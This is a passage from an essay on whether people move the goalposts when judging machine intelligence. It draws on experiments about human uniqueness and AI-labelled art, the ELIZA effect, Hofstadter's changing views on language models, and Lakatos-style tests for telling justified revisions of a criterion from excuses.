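All three could be true of the same person. The loss of mystery doesn't easily explain why plenty of people dismiss language models, since nobody can trace how a large model produces most of its answers. Perhaps "it only predicts the next word" feels like an explanation, although it leaves out how the model calculates which word is likely.

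Sometimes observers seem to have revised their standards when no individual has, because one group proposed a test and a different group dismissed the result. Scientific American connects rising standards with the lack of news coverage when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025. But Searle and Block had argued by 1981 that conversation could not prove intelligence, and people who agreed with them could dismiss the result without changing their standards.

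To find out how often people really revise their standards, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after a machine succeeds. Few studies have done this. Jacobs, in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports eleven experiments between 2020 and 2024 on how people attribute minds to AI, but they covered several different questions. Most of the relevant experiments instead compare people who have just been told about AI with people who have not.

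### Experiments on human uniqueness

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing these victories often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. They ran five studies with 5,111 people and published the results in 2023.

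The study began with 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering and recognising faces. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

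In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin got the same result when they only told people that AI was improving. The effect may be small even if it is reliable, because a study with 400 people in each group can usually detect an average difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

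Santoro and Monin had also expected readers of the AI article to downgrade the shared attributes, but the readers did not. They considered logic as essential to being human as before. This counts against the simplest version of Tesler's remark, that people disown an ability as soon as a machine has it.

Santoro and Monin called their finding "the AI effect", but they measured views of human nature, not of machines. Nobody in the main experiment had to say whether a computer that uses logic is intelligent. The result may not reflect defensiveness, either. People asked what is essential to a bicycle would probably mention the pedals more often after reading about motorcycles than after reading about wheelbarrows, though they have no reason to feel defensive about bicycles. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers point out that participants read about AI before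 ChatGPT made language models familiar, and wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

A smaller study, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), found a more complicated reaction. It surveyed 133 people before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. Afterwards, people rated their own minds as better at acting and feeling, but rated the human mind in general as less unique. They seem to have defended themselves while conceding something about people in general, which suggests that human uniqueness was not what they most wanted to protect.

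Machines can also lower people's opinion of other people. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines showed social and emotional abilities, people attributed a humanlike mind to them and then judged real people, particularly employees, to be less human. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities no human could have. People may therefore lose sight of the difference between humans and machines when a machine seems human, but stress it when the machine seems alien.

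### The label on a work of art

Art allows a more direct test, because experimenters can show people the same work and change only what they say about who made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked a work less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

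*Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* measured such effects in an experiment with about 250 people. Those who thought the artist was human reported stronger emotions than those who thought it was an AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, and credited the artist with more sensitivity, by 0.68 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought the artist was human would report the stronger emotion about 60% of the time and credit the artist with more sensitivity about 68% of the time. The label therefore affected people's opinion of the artist more than their emotional response.

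The same thing happens with writing. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which readers judged creative writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it. The researchers found this very hard to change.

These people may not be making a mistake. Creativity may depend partly on how a work came about. If a child hands in a wonderful poem and you discover that she copied it from a book, you will rightly think her less creative, even though the poem is the same. Even Millet's finding about beliefs can be explained without supposing that people feel threatened. Someone already convinced that only people can be creative will logically conclude that an AI's picture isn't creative.

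According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij, covering nearly 200 effect sizes, found that the AI label even changes how viewers perceive colour and brightness. This result is harder to excuse, because a picture's history may bear on its creativity but can't change its colours.

In 1950, before any computer could write a story, the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that thinking machines might eventually leave creative thinking as "about the only economic value of brains" (quoted in Bellaiche et al., 2023). The claim may be wrong in 2026, but it shows that psychologists have not simply fallen back on creativity since machines began to write.

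### ELIZA and over-attribution

People can also credit a machine with more understanding than it has. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words into questions. If a user mentioned being depressed, it replied that it was sorry to hear that. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in the program, and wrote that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a computer's words is now called the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter's example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

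*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing anticipated both the ELIZA effect, in which an ordinary person may imagine intelligence that isn't there, and its "conceptual dual", the AI effect, in which an expert may explain away real intelligence. On this account, Turing asked for average interrogators partly because experts would be too quick to see only mechanism.

ELIZA's users were perhaps less deluded than Weizenbaum thought. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many of them avoided questions that would confuse the program to keep up the illusion, which they would not have needed to do if they believed it understood them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam objected to his story about his secretary, who had seemed to take the program seriously. In her view, the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings, and the story showed her humanity rather than her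 stupidity. Talking to a machine as if it understood is therefore weak evidence that someone believes it does.

Surveys suggest that people are much readier to credit language models with thought than with feeling. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. They also gave AI systems in general a low rating for agency, which includes planning and acting, placing them between inanimate objects and ants.

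Infants and ants are very different standards, so the answer evidently depends a good deal on whether a survey asks about thinking or agency. Stone's participants may not have overrated ChatGPT, since no infant can summarise a contract. The case for over-attribution is stronger for feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that some users attribute emotions and consciousness to these systems, and that such beliefs often diverge from expert opinion.

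Researchers can also mislead themselves with the names they give their programs. McDermott warned his colleagues about this in 1976, two decades before he defended Deep Blue as a little bit intelligent. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage from an article by Melanie Mitchell. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until shown otherwise, assuming what the program is supposed to demonstrate. He recommended calling it "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. He also thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

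McDermott's exercise still works on terms such as "reasoning model" and "memory". If a company announces that its agent now has memory, a reader can replace the word with "a text file that the agent can search" and check which of the expected benefits still follow. The agent would still be able to look up a user's address, but the claim that it gets better at a job with practice would need separate evidence.

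Whether words have this effect on the public is less certain. Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues found in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* that the portrayal changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Stone varied whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors and found no effect. The results may differ because calling something a companion is a stronger hint than using a few metaphors in a news story.

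### Hofstadter and language models

Hofstadter is one of the few people whose revisions anyone can check, because he has put his predictions in writing for nearly half a century. After deciding in 1996 that chess does not require thought, he remained sceptical of AI for a long time. In 2022 he published a list of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they were serious. When asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a month and a year. According to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only an enormous amount of absorbed text.

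By the middle of 2023, Douglas Hofstadter had changed his mind about AI. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a podcast interview in which he explained why. He had grown up with rigid computers, on which a single typing error could ruin a program, and he saw AI as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly. He had expected it to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then programs mastered chess and Go, improved at translation, and began to answer difficult questions and write poetry. He said the collapse of his core beliefs was traumatic, and that GPT-4 felt to him as if it had something that merited the word "I".

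He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come out of a feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output and never loop back. Readers of the transcript pointed out that a language model processes each word it has produced before generating the next, so its output does loop back, though only as text.

This reaction does not fit the idea that observers revise their standards to defend human uniqueness. Hofstadter lowered his opinion of people instead of looking for another ability that only they have. He said that the mind might be less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and that he felt "diminished". Wishful thinking is unlikely to have led him to a conclusion that he hated and thought about every day. He could still be wrong, because fear can distort judgement as well as pride can.

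Hofstadter had only partly changed his mind. In the interview he said the models still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. These views are compatible, because a very intelligent adviser can be unreliable.

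Two years later, Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still frightened him, and he answered that all of today's AI did. In about 1993 he had written an essay titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" on whether our artificial successors would count as "us". He changed the date to 2093 a few years later, and in 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

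### When a revision is justified

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from May 2026, asks how to tell a false summit from a moved goalpost. A false summit looks like the top of a mountain until you reach it and see that the path goes on. Climbers who keep going still have the same destination in mind.

The essay illustrates this with a seminar on friendship with chatbots. One student had close friends known only through text, and had never thought about what made them friends. Comparing them with AI companions revealed an unspoken assumption that the friends would meet if either travelled near the other. Nobody had needed to state this condition while every possible friend had a body. Similarly, people may discover what they meant by "understanding" only when a machine has only part of it.

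The essay uses Lakatos's account of science to separate honest discoveries from excuses. Ptolemaic astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' paths. According to the essay, these accounted for existing observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it must be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there in 1846 and found Neptune. Both groups protected a theory from awkward evidence, but only the Newtonians did so with a new prediction that could have failed. By this standard, a new criterion for intelligence is sound if it comes with a new test and new predictions, and unsound if it only protects the conclusion that machines are not intelligent. The essay's example of a sound revision is the ARC-AGI series.

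The history of astronomy also shows that a sound revision can be wrong. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet and named it Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit. The proposal was still sound, because astronomers knew where to look for the planet and could find out that it was not there.

A new test alone is not enough, however. Anyone can write a harder quiz each year, and we learn little from a machine's failure on it unless the score predicts something beyond the quiz. It also helps to check whether critics stated their criterion before the machine succeeded, since it is easy to find a flaw in a test once you dislike the result. This check can't be decisive, as the friendship example shows, because people sometimes have a criterion without having noticed it. If critics fail this check,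 we should ask them for better reasons rather than dismiss their objection.

The other check is whether people would pass the same test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other beings against an inflated picture of human ability. For instance, a researcher might demand near-perfect grammar from a neural network while excusing people's slips as performance errors. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers often suspect a language model of passing a test without the ability it measures, like a student who cheats, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having the ability, like a student who is anxious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal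 to recognise human-like capacities in animals.

Here is how two common reactions to language models compare:

| Question | "Passing the bar exam doesn't make it a competent lawyer" | "It's just mimicry" |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a new test? | Yes, real legal work | None |
| Is there a new prediction? | Yes, that it will make mistakes that qualified lawyers rarely make | None |
| Did critics state the criterion beforehand? | Yes, in general terms | Often not |
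| Would people pass? | Most lawyers would | No, since people learn by imitation too |

GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam in 2023. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that the understanding people need to pass carries over to legal work, but whatever enabled a language model to pass may not. More generally, Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that success on benchmarks rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world.

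This holds machines to a different standard, but not an unfair one. Chollet had argued in 2019, before any language model passed the exam, that systems can gain skill from training data without gaining general ability. The prediction about mistakes also came true, as courts in several countries penalised lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases invented by chatbots. But if models stop inventing cases and can do a junior lawyer's work for a year, anyone who still dismisses the exam result will need a new prediction to support the objection.

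Monin told Simmons that people dismiss each advance as mimicry and pattern matching, and forget that humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. The complaint becomes testable if it adds that a mimic must fail at problems whose solutions nobody has written down. Roitblat's prediction of 2025 was close to this. It failed when language models solved open problems in mathematics, but like the prediction of the planet Vulcan, it was worth making because it could be tested. Someone who now calls the new proofs mimicry too, and cannot name anything mimicry would be unable to do, is adjusting the claim to fit the result and leaving no way to test it.

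The same questions apply to people who lower a standard. Brockman is willing to count written notes as memory, which relaxes the usual idea of learning from experience. This may be reasonable, since people rely on notebooks too. It also implies that agents with good notes will improve from month to month, as an employee does. Epoch AI's repeated board games had provided little evidence of this by July 2026, so the claim needs better support than the convenience of the new definition.
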